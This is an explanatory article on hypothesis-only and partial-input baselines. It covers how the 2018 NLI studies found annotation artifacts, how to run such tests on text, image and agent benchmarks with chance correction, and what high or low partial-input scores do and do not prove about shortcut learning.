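# Hypothesis-only baselines: testing whether an AI benchmark can be passed without the task

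## What the 2018 studies did and found

A hypothesis-only baseline tests a benchmark by removing an essential part of every question and scoring a model on what is left. A good score means that a model can pass the benchmark without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The name comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. In NLI, the missing part is the premise. The general term for this kind of test on any task is partial-input baseline. Two papers from 2018 made the check widely known. Both showed that fairly simple models could get more than half the answers right on the most popular NLI benchmarks without the premise.

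### How crowd workers wrote the benchmarks

One photo caption in the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." If the caption is true, "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must also be true, so the pair is labeled entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" could be true or false, so it is labeled neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is labeled contradiction.

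People wrote all three of those hypotheses on request. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 paid online workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This gave about 570,000 pairs, split equally among the three labels by design. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same method to build a second corpus, MultiNLI. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" test set from the other five.

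A label in such a corpus describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence alone should not reveal it. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The hypothesis follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and neither follows from nor contradicts one about two girls playing basketball. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis should therefore be no more accurate than one that always gives the most common label. That accuracy, called the majority-class baseline, is 34.3% on SNLI.

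However, this argument works only if the same kinds of sentence appear as hypotheses under all three labels. Whether they do depends on how the hypotheses were produced, since the definition of entailment doesn't guarantee it.

Similar assumptions had already failed on other tasks. One benchmark asked systems to choose the right ending to a four-sentence story from two options. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017), Schwartz, Sap and colleagues chose correctly 72.4% of the time using only the style of the endings. Guessing gives 50%, and the best system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher than theirs. The same person had written both endings in each pair, so the difference in style came from the instruction to write a right or a wrong one. In visual question answering, a model in *VQA* (Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015) scored 57.75% with the image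 and 50.39% without it. A model in *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) scored 19.43% with the image and 17.15% without it.

Tsuchiya ran the NLI version of the experiment in parallel with the two better-known papers. A Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words, scored 63.3% on SNLI's hypotheses. On SICK, a smaller NLI dataset that also describes everyday scenes, it scored 56.7%, exactly what always guessing the most common label would score. SICK's makers derived its sentences from existing ones using hand-written rules, which Tsuchiya suspects explains the difference.

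### Tell-tale words in SNLI and MultiNLI

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs. Trained only on hypotheses and labels, it scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched), against majority-class baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. (Those baselines fit MultiNLI's development sets better than its test sets, for which Williams and colleagues give 36.5% and 35.6%, but the difference barely affects the comparison.) Because fastText captures almost no sentence structure, it must have relied on surface features of the text.

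Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts: traces of the way people wrote or labelled the data that give away the label. To find them, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each class:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the class. With three equally common classes, the maximum is log 3, which a word reaches if it occurs in only one class. Rare words can reach that maximum by chance, so the researchers added 100 to the raw counts, which moves such words down the list.

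The results look like writing habits. Entailed hypotheses use generic words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar or "outdoors" for a beach, and replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add a detail that the premise does not settle, through modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") or a reason ("because"). Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never", and also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo. They often mention cats too, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The bamboo seller's three hypotheses follow the same habits. The entailed one gives a vague head count without gender, the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction contains "not".

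No single word accounts for much of the classifier's score. Each of the five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI appears in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradictions. The score comes from the combined effect of the workers' many writing habits.

The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more are neutral. Workers seem to have often written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The length effect is weaker in MultiNLI.

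The instructions may be partly to blame. Bowman and colleagues had shown every worker the same worked example, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (maybe) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). "Animals" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that the example primed the workers, but they had no comparison group with different instructions. MultiNLI's workers saw other examples, and the words that signal entailment there are different ("some", "something", "various"). But MultiNLI's premises are not photo captions either, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the premises.

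### The hard subset

A classifier can answer two thirds of SNLI without the premise, so Gururangan and colleagues tested how much the scores of ordinary NLI models depend on such examples. They split each test set into an "easy" part, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. They then retrained three leading full-input models, which receive both sentences, and scored them on each part. The best, DIIN, got 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, its score dropped slightly less, from 77.0% overall to 64.1% on the hard part.

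A score of 72.7% is still far above what a model could get on those examples from the hypothesis alone, so DIIN did use the premise. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the hard examples may also be harder for legitimate reasons. Newer models narrowed the gap without closing it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 91.7% on all of SNLI and 82.7% on the same hard subset.

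The hard subset has artifacts of its own. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a clue that the answer is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues raise this problem. They also point out that easy examples can still be correct, since a model ought to learn that a dog is an animal. The problem is that the dataset over-represents a few kinds of entailment and contradiction.

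### Ten datasets and three kinds of signal

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, asked how far the problem extended beyond SNLI and MultiNLI. They modified InferSent, a neural NLI model, to encode only the hypothesis, and trained it separately on ten datasets. They grouped the datasets by origin: in "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses; in "judged" datasets, the sentence pairs were produced automatically and people labelled them; and "recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

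| Dataset | Origin | Size | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority class (%) | Best published, 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI, matched (development set) | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.4 | 80.6 (test set) |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | none |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
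| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.5 |

On six of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On SPR it also beat the best published system, by 86.6% to 80.6%, but that system was only the baseline released with the dataset, so it was a low standard to beat.

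The largest gains are on the two elicited datasets, which fits the explanation about workers' habits. Poliak and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general rule about construction methods. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, at 10,000 examples or fewer. They may be cleaner, or the classifier may have had too little data to learn whatever clues they contain.

As for what the model had picked up, Poliak and colleagues found three different things. On SNLI it was give-away words again. They measured these by the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label:

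$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w, l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

That share was 1.00 for "Nobody" and contradiction, over 52 occurrences. Three of the ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction were forms of "sleep", and four expressed absence or negation ("Nobody", "alone", "no", "empty"). Saying that the person in the photo is asleep contradicts nearly any caption, and nothing in the instructions encouraged workers to try harder. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only model gained nothing, the word shares were much closer to even.

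FN+ has few give-away words, but its hypotheses are often ungrammatical. Its makers replaced a word in each premise with a candidate paraphrase, and a bad paraphrase can make the sentence ungrammatical, as when "the way the system works" becomes "the way the system creations". A model can then use bad grammar as a clue that the label is "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand. Of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. The sample is small and the result is only a correlation, but it fits with the fact that almost all of the model's gains came from the not-entailed class.

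The SPR case is different because real-world knowledge is enough to judge some hypotheses correctly. Its hypotheses attribute properties to participants in an event, such as being aware of it or being sentient. The hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and "Mr. Falls was sentient", correctly rejected "The campaign was sentient", and failed on vague subjects such as "Some" or "Each side". Whether experts or campaigns have minds does not depend on the premise.

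Calling that a defect requires further argument, since a system that had no idea whether campaigns can feel would understand English less well. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge is not strictly wrong, but they think interesting inference should depend on both sentences, and these items do not require both. They cite earlier work by Glickman and Dagan, who held that entailment is a useful notion only when the hypothesis is not already a fact about the world, as "Paris is the capital of France" is. SPR's high hypothesis-only score therefore counts against it as a test of reasoning from a premise, but much less as a test of word knowledge. The score alone does not show whether a model is relying on a giveaway word, such as "sleeping" in SNLI, or on word knowledge, such as the fact that experts are sentient in SPR, so one has to look at the words and the examples to tell.

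### When language models write the hypotheses

If hurried crowd workers cause artifacts, replacing them might remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested this in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Then they trained BERT, a small pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

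Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's hypotheses and agreed with the label for 94.3% of them, a slightly higher rate than for SNLI itself. But as a set, the hypotheses were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total. GPT-4's hypotheses also seem to contain the same patterns as the workers', only more consistently, because a BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI.

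Several give-away words came from the instructions, including "There" for GPT-4, "catch" for Llama and "couch" for Mistral. This somewhat supports the 2018 guess about priming, although language models are known to copy from their prompts and people may not do so in the same way. In a fuller follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak found that ten words were enough for over 60% accuracy on any of the three models' hypotheses, whereas on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the majority class.

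The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Thousands of people wrote for SNLI, and a help page warned them against reusing sentences. Each language model answered one caption at a time, with no record of how often it had already used the pool. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt and deliberately left the output unfiltered.

Hypothesis-only classifiers score lower on datasets that have been filtered. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write new pairs modeled on difficult MultiNLI examples, automatically discarded half of them, and had people revise and label the rest. A hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 41.6% on the result, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI subset of the same size.

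Most recently, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, to write an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, with rules against simple negation, hedging words and unequal lengths. In their pilot, some frequent words were still tied to particular labels, so they banned those words and regenerated any example that either of two filter models could solve. Only 2.07% of 23,712 candidates passed the first round. Native speakers reviewed the final set. Models prompted with the hypothesis alone then got F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 21 to 29, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence that the dataset is clean than a low fastText score would be, because a prompted model has not been trained on the dataset's quirks as a classifier would be. Later work therefore changes the 2024 picture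 only in part, since careful selection can greatly lower the hypothesis-only score but was still necessary with a better model.

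## How to run the test on text, image and agent benchmarks

A partial-input baseline has five steps: choosing what to hide, training or prompting a model on what is left, keeping its training items separate from its test items, comparing its score with the score expected from guessing, and reporting it beside the full-input score. A mistake at any step can hide a flaw in the benchmark or suggest one that isn't there.

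### Choosing what to hide

In NLI, a hypothesis-only test hides the premise. In a multiple-choice benchmark, a choices-only test hides the question and shows the model only the answer options. For questions about images or video, an image-free test hides the image or video.

Hiding the wrong part of each example can produce a low score even when the benchmark can be passed without the task. In SNLI, each premise comes with one hypothesis per label, so a classifier that sees only the premise receives the same input three times, gives the same answer each time and is right once. It would score about 33% however many give-away words the hypotheses contained. Before running a test, it is therefore worth checking whether the visible part can differ between labels.

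### Training a model or prompting one

Researchers can train a new classifier on the reduced questions, as in 2018, or prompt an existing model with them. A trained classifier can learn the dataset's quirks, while prompting mostly tests what the model has already learned or can infer.

A model that sees only the answer options can score much higher after fine-tuning than when prompted. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. The model scored 23% when prompted, and 41% on unseen questions after fine-tuning on options and correct answers. The researchers also tried GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. The correction lowers the scores of prompted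 models that don't see the question, but it did not lower the score of the fine-tuned model, which got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Prompting sometimes finds more questions that a model can answer without the images than training does. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the text-only model Qwen2-7B on the questions and options of several visual benchmarks. Training barely helped on MMMU, which consists of college-level questions about images. The score fell by 0.7 points on their main measure and rose by 5.4 points in plain accuracy. But when they prompted GPT-4o, a stronger model, without the images, it answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly, probably from general knowledge.

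VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, shows the opposite pattern. Training raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.7 to 42.7. Most of the questions came from templates, and the answers are often predictable. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Prompting alone would not have revealed this. The prompted model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as its 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark of questions selected to require the image. Training then added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

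A low score can also come from the model's limits. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks but learned nothing on those with ten options. Someone who had tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro had no shortcuts. Prompted models also lose points when they refuse to answer or ignore the required format. On the visual benchmark CV-Bench, many of Qwen2-7B's prompted answers began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored these as random guesses. If they had marked them wrong, the apparent gain from training would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and part of that would have come from the model learning to answer with an option letter.

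Running both versions makes sense. Brown and colleagues completed the whole training procedure on VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions in about 36 minutes on a single GPU.

### Keeping training and test items apart

A trained baseline must be tested on questions that were not in its training data. Many recent benchmarks have no separate training set. For these, Chandak and colleagues split the test questions at random, trained the baseline on one half and tested it on the other. Brown and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. They call this training on the test set, but no model is tested on a question from its own training data.

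Random splitting is not always enough, because several questions may concern the same room or document, and a model can use what it learned from one to answer another. Brown and colleagues checked this by keeping all questions about a scene in the same group. On VSI-Bench, the score of a random forest, a simpler classifier using hand-built features, fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain from training hardly changed (17.9 points before, 17.0 after), so most of what it had learned was not specific to a scene.

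### Correcting for chance

The tester then compares the score with chance accuracy or the majority-class baseline, whichever is higher. A model with no useful information still gets some answers right, so raw accuracy overstates how much of the benchmark a model can solve from the visible part alone.

A simple model of guessing gives a better estimate. Suppose that a share $s$ of the items is solvable from the visible part and the model always gets these right. On the rest it guesses, and is right with probability $c$. Its accuracy is then

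$$a = s + (1-s)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

SNLI has a hypothesis-only score of 67.0% and a majority-class baseline of 34.3%, so the solvable share is (0.670 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343), or about 50%. The clues therefore account for about half of the test, although the raw score is about two thirds.

A real clue in a hypothesis rarely settles the label. It usually just makes one label more likely, and the formula counts several such hypotheses as one solved item. The result is best read as a summary of how strong the clues are, and it doesn't identify which items are affected. It is also a minimum, because a better model might find more clues.

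The table applies the formula to the choices-only scores that Chandak and colleagues got from their fine-tuned model.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only (%) | Solvable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (no image either) | 10 | 51 | 46 |

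The scores for MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro are similar, at 39% and 41%, but the share corrected for chance is nearly twice as high for MMLU-Pro. Its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the total per question from four to ten. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the problem worse. Consistent with this, their classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model.

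One MMLU-Pro question shows how little a model may need. The task is to calculate the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen gas expands. Nine of the options are numbers followed by the unit J/K. The remaining option is "0", with no unit, and it is the correct one. (Some models can also reason their way from the options to the answer, which is a different skill from spotting a missing unit.)

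### Comparing with the full-input score

A partial-input score is most useful when compared with a full-input model's score on the same questions, with the same prompts and settings. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for four leading models, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. It left out the images or videos without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their full-input accuracy, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks.

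These percentages are ratios of raw accuracies, so they include lucky guesses. Guessing inflates them most on yes/no questions, which make up the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them would still appear to keep 67% of its accuracy.

On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 of 1,042 questions right without the images, or 43.8%. With them it scored 61.5%, so the ratio of the score without images to the score with them is 0.71. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having five options, so chance is 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 23.8 and 41.5 points, a ratio of 0.57. With four options, chance would be 25% and the ratio would be 0.51.

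The same calculation can be used to check the study's strongest claim. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark they tried, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. This is true whenever the ratio is above 0.5. The ratios below come from the exact image-free counts they give for three models on three benchmarks. Chance is 20% for MicroVQA and the medical exam benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 25% for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro that they used.

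| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Raw ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
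| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

By these figures, the claim fails for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks even before the correction. After the correction, four of the nine pairs fall below 0.5. The counts come from the runs that Asadi and colleagues used to filter the benchmarks, and their claim may rest on other runs with somewhat different scores. Still, "every" looks too strong. The weaker finding is well supported, since all three models scored far above chance without images on all three benchmarks.

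Asadi and colleagues also trained a baseline by fine-tuning a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably didn't include the questions. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers, so the result doesn't show who reads X-rays better. It is strong evidence that many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the text.

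The wording of the prompt also changes a model's score when the image is removed. In the runs described so far, the prompt still referred to an image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when the prompt implies there is an image, and stops doing so when told to guess. This is plausible, but they compared only two wordings on one model, and the new wording also asked for a written reason.

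In another check, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, which suggests the model had learned something about the benchmark in training. Anyone running an image-free test should therefore try several wordings, publish them and give the most weight to the highest score. Benchmark makers who screened their questions only with a "guess the answer" prompt may have kept many that a model can answer without the image.

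The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the study as evidence against visual understanding in these models. His conclusion goes further than the data support, since images added at least 16 points in every row of the table, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

Two follow-up papers accept the effect and study it further. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image and looks for signs of the difference inside the models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to decline when the image does not support an answer, using blank images, wrong images from the same field and images from a different field. These variants are also useful in an image-free test, because a model that notices a missing attachment may not notice a blank image.

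### Simple rules on agent benchmarks

Failure-attribution benchmarks test whether a model, called the judge, can find where an AI agent went wrong on a long task. The judge gets the log of a failed run and has to name the step or agent that caused the failure. This should require comparing steps. If an agent announces that a book is ready to be put away, the judge can tell only from the earlier steps that the agent never found the book. The test therefore shows the judge a step without the rest of the run. The baseline can be as simple as always blaming the last step.

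*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested that rule on failed runs from τ-bench, in which agents handle airline and retail customers. In three of five groups of runs, the last step was the labelled one in 67% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o and the other methods tested did worse. In most of these runs, no single step had made success impossible, so by convention the label went to the step where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1%. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule was hardly better than chance.

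The rule is also weak where labels follow other conventions. The best position rule scored 12% and 16% on the two parts of Who&When, an earlier benchmark, and 5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend measuring the rule's accuracy separately for each benchmark. They pick the most accurate of "always first", "always middle" and "always last" on half of the runs, then measure its accuracy on the other half, because using the same runs for both would overstate it. They then report how far the judge's accuracy exceeds the rule's. The expected accuracy of random guessing is the average of $1/n$ across runs, where $n$ is the number of steps in a run.

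Other rules exploit the way researchers create failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, whose makers inject an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In ALFAgent, one of its agent systems, the written reasoning stops right after that step. A rule that blames the last step containing reasoning was correct in 310 of 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, was correct in 58.8%. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found all 311 errors, even though Xu and Gao trained and tested it on different tasks. In a second system, smolagents, the reasoning nearly always continues to the end, and the classifier still found 95.2% of the errors. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the wording carries traces of the injection or just states the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to notice.

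Judges can learn such clues from a benchmark's labels. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models as judges on ALFAgent, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning to the steps after the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been fine-tuned on ALFAgent, lost at most nine points.

A tie with a simple baseline can also hide differences. On AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural ones, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier found more of the injected errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). On Aegis, where the judge must name every faulty agent in a team, a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1, a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named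 exactly the right agents in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

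## What a high or a low score proves

A high partial-input score proves only that the data contain a cue to the answer. If a model succeeds without part of the input, the rest of the input must help to predict the label. People also cite such scores as evidence that a full-input model uses this cue, or that it lacks the ability the benchmark is named after. Neither claim follows, because a full-input model trained on the same data may have learned the cue, the task or some mixture of the two.

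If researchers prompt the same model with and without the hidden part, they also learn that this model can use the cue when it has no other information. They don't learn whether it does so when it has the whole question.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the usual account of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. To illustrate this, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

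At least three rules fit the original pictures: look at the shape, look at the position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the right answers on a test set with the same layout, so distinguishing them requires pictures on which their answers differ. Similarly, in NLI, the rule "sleeping means contradiction" and genuine inference give the same answers on much of SNLI, so a high score there is consistent with either.

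Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal psychology, and recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its score. They describe rats that seemed to distinguish colors in a maze but were smelling the paint. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability. It does not prove that the ability is absent, and Geirhos and colleagues say that a strong baseline doesn't mean neural networks cannot acquire high-level abilities.

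By then there was good evidence that NLI models did rely on shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The rule works if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It fails for the same hypothesis if the premise is "The judge paid the actor". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it, so training on it favors the rule.

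The researchers used templates to write a new test set, HANS. Half of its 30,000 examples contradict the rule or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right where the rule gives the right answer, but mostly scored under 10% where it gives the wrong one, although guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so they were probably not using the rule.

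The four models had clearly learned something other than inference from MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models were capable of learning better. They retrained them after adding 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of the original training data. Nearly all of the failures disappeared, except in a model that ignores word order. Some of the improvement probably came from memorizing templates. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added data, BERT did well on some of the omitted types and scored 0% on others.

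Later models did much better on such sentences. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 was right on every example where plain word overlap gives the wrong answer, and on 74% to 80% of those that contradict the two narrower rules. Adding an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to MultiNLI hypotheses hurt GPT-4's accuracy more, reducing it from 85.6% to 54.3%. Negation is a sign of contradiction in MultiNLI, so the old artifact may be responsible, although such odd sentences could also confuse a model for other reasons.

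### Cues that a low score misses

A low score does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, mainly because a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect shortcuts that require both sentences, such as the word-overlap rule. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting code words in an NLI dataset. The table below shows an example with three code words for premises (A, B, C) and three for hypotheses (D, E, F).

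| | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has E | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has B** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |

Suppose that all nine combinations are equally common and the rest of the text gives nothing away. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis learns nothing from D, which occurs equally often with each label. The same goes for a classifier that sees only the premise. But a classifier that sees both code words knows the label for certain:

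$$p(\text{entailment} \mid D) = p(\text{entailment} \mid A) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad p(\text{entailment} \mid A, D) = 1.$$

Both partial-input baselines would score 33%, and a nine-cell lookup table that understood no English would score 100%.

Real data contain weaker cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The "hard" examples are the 29.9% that the original model got wrong, so the gain of 4.5 points amounts to 15% of them. Not all of that gain comes from artifacts, since a premise that mentions a dog is a legitimate reason to doubt a hypothesis about a cat. But the hard subset was meant to contain examples that require reading the premise, and this model saw only one word of it.

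The words shared by premise and hypothesis are another such cue. *Data Checklist* (2024) measures "usable information", which is roughly how much a given type of model can learn about the label from an input. In SNLI, the shared words carry almost 30% of it. This fits the earlier finding that workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. (A hypothesis-only model sees the shared words too, but it can't tell that they are shared.)

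Refusals can also hide a cue. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical benchmark questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Without the images, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often refused to answer. GPT-5 scored 37.7% on the same questions.

### Testing whether a full-input model uses the cue

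One way to test whether a full-input model relies on a cue is to leave the cue in place and change the rest of the question so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that relies on the cue will keep giving the old answer.

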